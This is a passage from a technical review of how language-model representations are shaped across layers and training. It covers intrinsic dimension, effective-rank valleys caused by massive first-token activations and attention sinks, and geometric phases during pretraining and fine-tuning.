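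The low points probably reflect the number of dimensions in the protein and image data. Other researchers had estimated 6 to 12 dimensions for protein sequences by comparing aligned sequences directly. The low point of 22 for images is within the range of 13 to 24 found at the output of convolutional networks that classify images from the same dataset.

Training still affected how intrinsic dimension varied across layers. In iGPT-L with its random initial weights, intrinsic dimension was flat across the layers. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the peak appeared early in training, and the intrinsic dimension of the later layers fell to its low values afterwards.

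### A peak in the middle of language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. All five models have 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. They drew 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and kept the last token of each sequence. They then used Gride to estimate the dimension of samples of 10,000, choosing a number of neighbours at which the estimate was fairly stable.

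Intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, hundreds of times smaller than the models' width. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the output was lower than the first, except in OLMo, where they were equally high. The first peak also appeared in a smaller and a larger Pythia model. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT.

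Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers only when the model is trained and the text is coherent, but it can be low without training or without coherent text. Pythia with its random starting weights had no peak, and its intrinsic dimension was lower at every layer than after training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, the trained models' intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. The vocabulary effect that Osman and colleagues found when they compared nouns with prepositions is unlikely to explain the difference between shuffled and coherent text. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, so both kinds of sample should end in about equally many different words.

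Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage where a model completes its first full linguistic analysis of the input. They trained small classifiers to predict properties of the input from each layer. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering sentence length but came close to their best scores at detecting swapped words and implausible wording. Valeriani and colleagues, however, found the clearest information about meaning at the low point after the peak. The two studies used different types of data and different methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and judged meaning by whether a point's nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. Neither study tested whether changing a layer's dimension changes the model's abilities, so the link between the peak and linguistic analysis remains a correlation.

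*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, a larger survey of 28 models, found a similar hump, but mainly in different vectors, the outputs of the feed-forward blocks before the model adds them to the residual stream. The dimension of the hidden representations changed more gradually. Larger models tended to peak earlier in the network and finish at a lower dimension. The survey used three estimators, all applied to the last token of multiple-choice questions. Questions written to one template are likely to end in the same token, so the estimates probably describe how a single token varies with its context.

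Osman and colleagues tested whether the middle peak depends on this kind of choice. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 texts each, with final words ranging from one repeated noun to 10,000 different nouns, and used between 16 and 512 neighbours. In Qwen3-8B, the middle peak appeared both when a point's neighbours ended in the same word and when they ended in other words, which is good evidence that the peak is not an artifact of one sampling scheme. They did not test untrained models or shuffled text, so their results do not show whether both versions of the peak depend on training.

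Osman and colleagues also found a sharper second peak near the output, but only in datasets at the boundary between the two cases. Up to the middle layers, almost all of a point's nearest neighbours ended in the same word. In the last layers, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the datasets with the most varied nouns. At the boundary, the estimate therefore switches from measuring variation within words to variation between words in later layers, and they consider the second peak an artefact of this switch. The late peaks that Cheng and colleagues saw could have a similar origin, because a random sample of text contains a few very common final words and many rare ones. Repeating their measurement with an equal number of texts for each final word would test this.

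### Many texts or one text

A cloud of the last tokens of many texts has one point per text, while a cloud of all the tokens in one text shows how those tokens differ. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured single-text clouds in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and estimated each text's dimension with the Gride estimator, using the second and fourth nearest neighbours.

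The dimension again peaked, usually in the early to middle layers. It was on the order of 10 for the tokens of one text, compared with about 40 for last tokens from many texts. Part of this gap may come from sampling, because a single text repeats common words and its neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

Shuffling raised the peak dimension for the tokens of one text. It lowered the peak for last tokens from many texts, as Cheng and colleagues had also found. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the rise by saying that shuffling destroys shared meaning, which they expect to lower the dimension. But they explain the fall by saying that shuffled texts share less meaning with one another. A loss of shared meaning would then raise the dimension in one cloud and lower it in the other.

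A more consistent explanation may be that the dimension reflects how many differences between contexts the model can use. The last tokens of coherent texts on different subjects have meaningfully different contexts, and shuffling removes most of these differences. Tokens within one coherent text share a subject, and shuffling replaces this shared context with a different, unpredictable one for each token. This explanation fits both results, but it needs a direct test. Viswanathan and colleagues had no untrained baseline, so it is unclear whether the increase within a shuffled text depends on training.

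In Llama, replacing even 10% of the words in Wikipedia passages with random ones raised the dimension of each passage's tokens. Replacing more words raised it further, until the effect levelled off with around 40–60% of the words replaced.

The two kinds of measurement also relate intrinsic dimension to prediction in ways that seem to conflict but can both hold. Surprisal is the average of $-\ln p$, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so a low value means good predictions. Viswanathan and colleagues compared 2,244 texts within one model and found that those with higher surprisal had a higher intrinsic dimension, with rank correlations of about 0.7 in OPT. Cheng and colleagues compared different models and found a correlation of −0.46 between surprisal and the height of the peak, and one of 0.65 between surprisal and how late the peak began. A difficult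 text can increase the dimension in any given model while better models have higher peaks on the same text.

An earlier study of last tokens supports this reading. It compared different corpora within OPT and found a correlation of 0.51, although a second estimator gave only 0.13. The evidence that better models have higher peaks is weak. It comes from five models measured on three corpora each, and the correlation of −0.46 has a p-value of 0.09 even if we treat the 15 points as independent.

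### How intrinsic dimension can rise while effective rank is low

In the middle layers, a neighbour-based estimator can give a high dimension while a spectral measure gives a low one. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) computed the share of variance along the strongest principal direction in centred representations of Wikipedia text. In decoder-only models, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama-2 and Falcon, this share was highest in the middle layers. A single dominant direction makes the participation ratio, a spectral measure, low however evenly the rest of the variance is spread.

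In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions at once, the share was much more even across layers. Reading direction is one possible reason, and normalisation is another. BERT normalises the residual stream at the end of every block, while many decoders normalise only a copy of it, so extreme values can build up more easily in those decoders. Razzhigaev and colleagues followed the share through training only in decoders, so they had no untrained encoder to compare with.

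An idealised example shows how one measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose a layer holds 10,000 tokens, which all vary with a variance of 1 in each of 20 directions. Ten of them also lie 500 units away from the rest along one extra direction. In a later layer, the ordinary variation covers 40 directions and the ten extreme tokens lie 1,000 units away.

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
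| Intrinsic dimension around an ordinary token | 20 | 40 |
| Effective rank, all tokens | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Effective rank, without the ten extreme tokens | 20 | 40 |

The ten tokens are 0.1% of the sample, but they produce more than 90% of the variance because variance grows with the square of distance. They barely affect an estimator of intrinsic dimension because they are not among the nearest neighbours of ordinary tokens. Massive activations create such extreme tokens, usually at the start of a text, and could explain why spectral entropy falls in middle layers in some measurements.

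The choice of tokens may also explain why Schulte and Rügamer found that the two kinds of measure agreed. They used only the last token of each passage, which leaves out first tokens. But the measures can disagree even without extreme tokens. If all the tokens are spread widely along one direction, that direction can hold most of the variance but still counts as only one dimension near any given point.

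Schulte and Rügamer also examined the distances behind the rising estimates and found that, in the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1. If every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.2, the two-nearest-neighbour formula gives a dimension of $1/\ln 1.2$, or about 5.5. If both distances increase by 3, to 4 and 4.2, the estimate rises to $1/\ln 1.05$, or about 20.5. Doubling both original distances instead would leave the estimate at 5.5.

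The growth in vector length over the layers of all three models is therefore not enough to explain the rise. The layers must also have changed the shape of the cloud, possibly by adding a little independent variation in many directions. This would separate close neighbours without adding much to the total variance.

### Why different models give similar values

Dimension estimates in the tens for models with thousands of coordinates might reflect a property that trained transformers share, but they could also come from the estimator or the text.

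Estimators underestimate high dimensions by more than low ones, which could make models look more alike than they are. But they can still detect differences. The two-nearest-neighbour method gave values between 5 and 32 at different layers of the same protein model, and Gride gave different values for coherent and shuffled text and for trained and untrained models. Bias is likely to matter most at the peaks, where the dimension is highest, so the size of the peaks is less certain than their presence.

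When estimates agree, this is also partly because the studies used similar texts. Cheng, Viswanathan, Schulte and Osman, each with colleagues, all measured Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on text from Wikipedia or the Pile, so they repeated much the same measurement. Lee and colleagues had already shown with generated sentences that the estimate depends on the text.

Viswanathan and colleagues give a practical example of the same dependence. A simple classifier given only the intrinsic dimension of a prompt at each layer of Llama separated malicious from benign prompts with 90–94% accuracy on three datasets. In one dataset, the benign examples came from the Pile and the attacks from a separate collection, so the classifier may have detected the type of text instead of its intent. Either way, the dimension differed systematically between kinds of text within one model.

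Expressing intrinsic dimension as a percentage of hidden width can make the values look more uniform than the evidence warrants. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and described an intrinsic dimension of 1–3% of the width as part of a universal pattern. That range fits either a constant dimension or one that grows in proportion to the width. For example, a constant dimension of 20 is 2.6% of a width of 768 and 1% of a width of 2,048.

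Different models give different values even when they are measured in the same way, so text and estimator don't explain all of the variation. Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks among the five models that Cheng and colleagues compared, although all five had the same width and number of layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a higher intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, in TinyLlama-1.1B than in Bloom-1.1B, which has about the same number of parameters. TinyLlama has a width of 2,048 and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while Bloom has a width of 1,536 and was trained on 341 billion. They also differ in vocabulary, training text and whether they tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

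## Experiments that remove extreme activations

In many decoder-only models, the hidden representations of the tokens in a single text seem to lose most of their dimensions in the middle layers and regain them near the output. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed the entropy H of the table of hidden representations for one text, without subtracting the mean vector. H is the logarithm of the effective rank. It is calculated from the squared singular values, which show how the table's energy (the sum of its squared entries) is divided among perpendicular directions.

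In Pythia-410M, this entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and later work calls this pattern a compression valley. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper valleys. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT and changed little across the layers of Mamba. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the same high-low-high pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

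Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting tokens from left to right leads a model to filter out detail in its middle layers. They also found a valley in AIM, an image transformer that predicts patches in order, but not in four image transformers trained in other ways.

### One very long vector

Many attention heads in the same middle layers give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can have nearly the same effect by attending to a token that contributes a vector near zero.

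*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces both patterns to massive activations. On this account, the feed-forward part of an early layer adds a very large vector to the first token's representation, and skip connections carry it through the middle layers. The first row of the table becomes so long that one singular value accounts for nearly all the energy, and the entropy falls. Near the output, the tokens' lengths become similar again and the entropy recovers. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports an extreme value of 17,536 in one coordinate of the first token at layer 8 of a model with ordinary attention.

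The link between length and entropy is a theorem. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the most energy that the table has along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes M, and every other token contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle to the first. If αR is the total of those other contributions, then

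$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

where α is 0 if all the other tokens are at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along its line. With c = M/R, the leading direction's share of the energy is at least p, and the entropy has an upper bound:

$$p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},\qquad H\le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

Here r is the rank of the table. The last term corresponds to the case where the remaining energy spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions, which gives the highest possible entropy.

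Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. The first vector has a squared length of 9,900 and each of the other 99 has a squared length of 1. Then R is 99, c is 100, α is 0 and p is 100/101, so one direction holds 99% of the energy. The bound is exact here and gives H = 0.101.

| Measure | All 100 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the leading direction, uncentred | 99% | 1% |
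| Effective rank, uncentred | 1.11 | 99 |
| Effective rank, centred | 1.11 | 98 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0 | 0 |

The effective rank is close to 1, even though the 99 ordinary tokens are as spread out as they can be and lengthening the first token's vector from 1 would not move them. Centring doesn't help, because subtracting the mean of the 100 vectors removes only a hundredth of the first token's vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it stays at 0. Scaling every vector to length 1 would also solve the problem, raising the uncentred effective rank to 100.

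The theorem therefore proves that a sufficiently long first vector lowers this entropy, but not that the other tokens lose information. A table with the same low entropy could contain 99 perfectly distinct tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they describe the middle layers as a phase in which the model keeps high-level context and discards redundancy.

The first token may also explain the contrasts that Skean and colleagues attributed to left-to-right prediction. BERT normalises at the end of each block, which keeps the lengths of its token vectors similar. It also reads in both directions, so none of its tokens is restricted to attending only to itself, as the first token in a decoder is. Skean and colleagues also found that entropy fell mainly after the skip connections, while the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts showed only mild compression.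 This pattern would arise if one layer added a large vector that the residual stream then carried to later layers.

### Removing the contribution

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, attention sinks and the length of the first token's vector in Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They found similar results on code, web text and harder mathematics. They also tested Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-OSS-120B, but on only one problem. Changes in the length of the first token's vector from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theoretical bound on entropy was almost equal to the measured value.

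In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises because all tokens start with long vectors and the early layers shorten every vector except the first token's. The entropy depends on the ratio of the vectors' lengths, so a valley can form without the first token's vector growing.

To test the cause, the researchers deleted the feed-forward output for the first token at the layers where its massive activation arose, and left its attention output and all other tokens' updates in place. In Llama 3 8B, deleting it at the first layer alone kept the first token's length within twice that of other tokens, compared with about 100 times without the deletion. The share of heads with an attention sink fell from 85–100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and deleting a single stage removed only part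 of the compression.

This is strong evidence that the massive activation causes the valley in these models. The evidence about sinks is weaker because the researchers also report models in which sinks persisted after the valley disappeared.

The intervention also changes the rest of the computation. Without a sink, heads must attend to other tokens, so the representations of ordinary tokens may differ from those in the original model. A simpler test would leave the model intact and omit the first row from the table before computing the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report that value.

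### Where massive activations begin

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a layer in each of ten models where the first token's vector suddenly grows by a factor of several hundred. It was layer 2 in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer stayed the same across several kinds of task and prompt lengths from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

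In that layer, the normalisation before the feed-forward part enlarges the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward part then amplifies it much further. When Shi and colleagues removed the normalisation, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward part, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth. The layer is therefore the main source of massive activations in this model, but not the only one.

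Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explained why the first token triggers the growth. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text, and this matrix turns its vector towards a particular direction s. The feed-forward part of these models multiplies two linear functions of its input h, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k, the output is approximately

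$$f_k(h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda_k$. In Llama 2 7B, the affected coordinates share almost the same s, which is why they become large together. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced a massive activation when placed first in a text. Near the output, one or a few layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel it.

The two papers agree on layer 7 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues identified layers 4 and 5, while Shi and colleagues listed only layer 4. The Llama results are harder to reconcile, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened at the first layer of Llama 3 8B, well before the layer that Shi and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between model versions may explain this. The first token's activation may also grow in stages, so that the layer identified depends on how large an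 increase counts as the start.

Massive activations come from training. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) found none in a copy of its model with random weights.

### Training models without massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. Perplexity is the exponential of surprisal, so lower values mean better predictions.

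| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Attention outputs multiplied by gates that depend on the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

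A transformer can therefore predict text equally well without massive activations, and it can have attention sinks without them too. Massive activations can also occur when few heads have sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470, but only 13% of heads had a sink.

These results contradict the idea that sinks and massive activations are always two effects of one mechanism. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the entropy valley also disappears. The theorem predicts a shallower valley only if the first token's vector also becomes shorter relative to the other tokens' vectors, and its largest coordinate alone does not determine that relative length.

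A model trained with massive activations may still depend on them. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest coordinates of the first token in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the model's accuracy on a science quiz fell from 87% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Masking random coordinates instead lowered accuracy to 58%, so part of the drop came from disturbing the token, regardless of which coordinates were masked.

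Massive activations also cannot explain every change in the spectrum. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared prompts at the same layer of the same model before a sink had formed. They found that summaries of the centred spectrum helped predict how soon the sink would appear, even when they controlled for simple measures of extreme values. In Qwen3, sinks formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups.

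Yang and Song then altered only the singular values, keeping the mean vector, the directions and the total centred energy fixed. Compared with random changes of the same size, this slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The effect of the singular values on sinks therefore varies by model.

### What remains for ordinary tokens

In Llama 3 8B, one token causes the steep part of the valley, since the entropy no longer fell to 0.02 after the intervention. It still fell to 0.4–0.5, which is low, but how low depends on the unit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues label their plots as normalised entropy but also refer to the values as bits. If the values are shares of the maximum, a 100-token text at 0.4–0.5 has an effective rank of about 6 to 10, but if they are bits, the effective rank is only 1.3 to 1.4.

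On the first reading, an offset shared by all tokens could explain the rest. If ordinary tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and spread evenly around their mean, the uncentred table would have a normalised entropy of 0.43. Subtracting that mean would then show variation along nearly all the available dimensions. However, Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 between the last tokens of different passages in Llama-3.1-8B, and an offset that small would leave the entropy at 0.90. Either tokens within one text are much more alike than tokens from different texts, or tokens vary along relatively few directions even after centring. Computing the centred effective rank of the intact model's activations, excluding the first token, would distinguish the two.

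Excluding the first token matters most for spectral measures computed over all the tokens of a text. These include the entropy that Skean and colleagues used and the share of variance along the strongest direction, which Razzhigaev and colleagues found to peak in the middle layers of decoders. The finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues should be repeated without first tokens, because centring would not have removed the effect of those tokens.

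Sentence averages from layers with massive activations need the same precaution, because the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text. If two texts like the one in the example share that vector but have unrelated ordinary tokens, their averages have a cosine similarity of 0.99. This could contribute to high similarities between sentence vectors, such as those Parupudi measured, if the chosen layer comes before the model cancels the massive activation.

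An extreme first token distorts the average cosine between individual tokens much less, because it appears in only 2% of the pairs among 100 tokens. It also has little effect on estimates of intrinsic dimension from near neighbours, and measurements that use only each text's last token exclude it. But Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can have massive activations too, so a text's last token may also be extreme. Researchers should therefore exclude tokens by vector length as well as by position.

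## How the geometry changes during pretraining

Checkpoints let researchers follow a network from its random starting weights through training, while a released model gives them only the end point. Because the architecture stays fixed, any change in geometry between checkpoints must come from training.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank and α-ReQ across checkpoints of two model families, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and computed both measures on the last layer's hidden representations of each text's last token. The sample leaves out first tokens, so their massive activations can't have distorted the results.

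### Three phases in OLMo-2 and Pythia

While the training loss fell almost steadily, effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The first fall was rapid and coincided with learning-rate warm-up, the start of training, when the optimiser's steps grow to their full size. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. It shrank again in the compression-seeking phase, as variance concentrated along the strongest principal directions. α-ReQ moved the opposite way, but this adds little evidence because it is computed from the same spectrum. Late in its training, OLMo-2 7B seemed to expand and compress once more, so there may be more than three phases.

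Early checkpoints also produced repetitive text. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B wrote that "the sky was a dark, dark, dark" and kept repeating "dark". After 920,000 steps, it wrote coherent short scenes. Li and colleagues link the repetition to the collapse in rank, but a model that has learned little beyond the most frequent words would probably repeat itself regardless of its geometry.

The pattern held when the researchers changed the number and length of the texts for OLMo-2 1B and the dataset for Pythia, and it also appeared in intermediate layers. One version of the paper limits this claim of stability to models with at least 1 billion parameters, but the conference version drops the limit. Both versions report the three phases in smaller models, though most of the checks were on large ones.

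These phases describe how variance spreads around the mean, not whether the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Average cosine similarity changed on a different schedule in Machina and Mercer's Pythia-410M checkpoints.

### Memorised phrases and factual questions

To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, a lookup table that finds the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts which tokens followed it there. Their memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that a Pythia model and the ∞-gram model give to the same answers. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, 89% of the lookups matched five tokens or fewer, so the score mostly reflects short phrases.

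In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, memorisation rose while effective rank expanded, peaked near the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer and then rose suddenly, mostly during compression. Li and colleagues concluded that models learn short-range statistics while their representations expand, and learn to combine information over longer distances while their representations compress.

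The difference between the two tests may have a simpler cause. On SciQ, a model only has to rank the right option above three others, so partial knowledge raises its score. On TriviaQA, it has to produce the answer itself, and its accuracy can stay near zero until its knowledge is nearly complete. If so, accuracy on TriviaQA would rise late with or without compression.

Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models use. They removed either the strongest principal directions from the representations or all the other directions, then measured SciQ accuracy again.

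| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Without the top 50 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, so the 50 directions with the most variance were almost useless on their own, and the models did as well without them. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy improves because compression gathers useful information into the dominant directions. A low effective rank in a trained model also doesn't justify discarding the weak directions, at least for this task.

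### A linear model with the same phases

Li and colleagues looked for the simplest system that would go through the same phases. Their toy model multiplies an input by one matrix to get d features, then multiplies the features by a second matrix to get one score per class, with each class standing for a vocabulary token. It uses softmax and cross-entropy as a language model does, but has no attention or non-linear layers.

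Let F be the table of features, with one row per input, and W the classifier, with one column per class. Let E contain the errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for the others. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

$$\dot F=-\eta\,E\,W^\top,\qquad \dot W=-\eta\,F^\top E$$

Each matrix grows in the directions that the other already uses. If $F^\top F=WW^\top$ at the start, the equality holds throughout training, so the two matrices share their singular values $\sigma_i$ and their directions in feature space. Li and colleagues then derived how each singular value changes:

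$$\dot\sigma_i=-\eta\,g_i\,\sigma_i,\qquad g_i=u_i^\top E\,v_i$$

Here $u_i$ describes how strongly each input uses direction i, and $v_i$ how strongly each class uses it. The factor $g_i$ is large and negative when the remaining errors match the pattern given by $u_i$ and $v_i$. At the start of training, its size depends on the number of examples in the largest class, so the model learns frequent classes first. A direction also grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, which Li and colleagues describe as a bias towards storing new information in dominant directions.

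Proportional growth alone cannot lower effective rank. Suppose two directions have singular values of 2 and 1, so they hold 80% and 20% of the variance and the effective rank is 1.65. If both singular values double, the shares and the rank stay the same. If the first doubles while the second grows by only half, the shares become 88% and 12%, and the rank falls to 1.45. Compression therefore requires $g_i$ to favour the dominant direction, which the theorem does not establish.

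The evidence for compression in the toy model comes from simulation. At first, the features and classifier vectors of the frequent classes separated and their directions aligned. Both sets of vectors then spread out, predictions for frequent classes became more confident, and effective rank rose. Finally, the rare classes began to separate, and because no unused directions were left, the model placed them along existing ones. After about 200 steps, the largest eigenvalue grew faster than the second, and effective rank fell.

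This sequence required that some classes be much more frequent than others and that there be fewer features than classes. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, effective rank still rose steadily to a plateau, but the later compression did not occur.

Nearly every language model meets both conditions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and word frequencies are very uneven in any language. If the mechanism carries over to transformers, compression should be general, and the two conditions can't explain why one ordinary model compresses more than another. Models that read and predict bytes would be a good test because they have only about 256 tokens. A byte model with 768 dimensions should expand without compressing.

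It is far from certain that the mechanism carries over to language models. The derivation assumes that all inputs are at right angles to one another, so that learning from one text doesn't affect predictions for another, but language models depend on that effect. The toy model does prove that cross-entropy and gradient descent can produce expansion followed by compression without attention.

### Changes after pretraining

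Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it as an assistant. Li and colleagues studied this process in Tülu 3.1, which AI2, the institute behind OLMo, built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the response that raters preferred in each pair. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write responses and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

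Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell throughout RLVR. For DPO, Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on the loss, which for one pair of responses is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much training has raised the probability of the preferred and the rejected response. This has the same form as contrastive losses in image models, which train a network to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones and tend to spread representations out.

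They linked the fall during RLVR to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR improved pass@16 but lowered pass@256. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on some problems but stops solving others. For example, a model that solves every problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256 of 92%, while a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

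Li and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining, using Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on held-out conversations from Anthropic-HH but a higher loss on a different set, AlpacaFarm. Another language model also compared responses from the copies fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH with responses from copies fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. The win rate of the Anthropic-HH copies fell from 14% to 9% with more pretraining. The effective rank of the starting checkpoints rose along with the amount of pretraining, so either could be responsible for these changes.

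The Tülu results are better evidence that geometry depends on the training method, because the architecture stayed the same and all three stages continued from one set of weights. But the stages differed in their data as well as their loss, and Tülu 3.1 went through them in only one order. RLVR might affect a model differently if two earlier stages had not already raised its rank.

### Compression of information about tokens

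Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, also report expansion followed by compression, but they mean something else by the words. They ask how much a hidden representation reveals about the token it stands for and about the token that comes next. For each layer, they scale every vector to length 1 and compare it with 100 random directions. Softmax turns the 100 cosines into probabilities, and averaging these over all tokens gives a distribution with entropy H(Z). They repeat the calculation for each input token x separately and take the difference:

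$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-\sum_x P(x)\,H(Z\mid X=x)$$

The difference is large when all occurrences of "bank" point in one direction and other words point elsewhere, and small when the direction of "bank" varies widely with context. Conklin and colleagues call this quantity complexity, and they call the same calculation with the next token, Y, expressivity. The values are averages over all layers, computed on 10,000 texts from C4, another web collection.

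In this sense, a model compresses when it discards information about its input that does not help predict the output. The theoretical optimum in this analysis is the line where complexity equals expressivity. OLMo-2 7B and 32B first gained information about both input and output. At about the time the loss began to level off, they started to move slowly towards the line. OLMo-2 1B completed this first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the line. SmolLM2 1.7B, from a family of small models trained on unusually large amounts of text, went through both phases but did not come close to the line. The two smaller SmolLM2 models barely compressed, although their published checkpoints begin late in training and may miss part of the process.

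These results suggest that small models compress their representations less readily, but the Pythia models showed the opposite pattern. Pythia-1.4B compressed, while Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues explain this by the amount of training text. Every Pythia model received the same amount, about 7.5% of what OLMo-2 1B received, so Pythia-6.9B had fewer tokens per parameter than Pythia-1.4B.

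| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 trillion | about 40 | still expanding |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.3 trillion | about 210 | compressing |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4 trillion | about 570 | compressing |
| OLMo-2 1B | 4 trillion | about 4,000 | drifting away from the optimum |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | about 6,500 | some compression, far from the optimum |

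A model with too little text per parameter may not have finished expanding, and one with too much may lack the capacity to compress it. But with only five models, an explanation that allows compression to fail with either too little or too much text will fit almost any result. The families also differ in their text and training settings. The table does rule out a simple rule that larger models compress and smaller ones do not.

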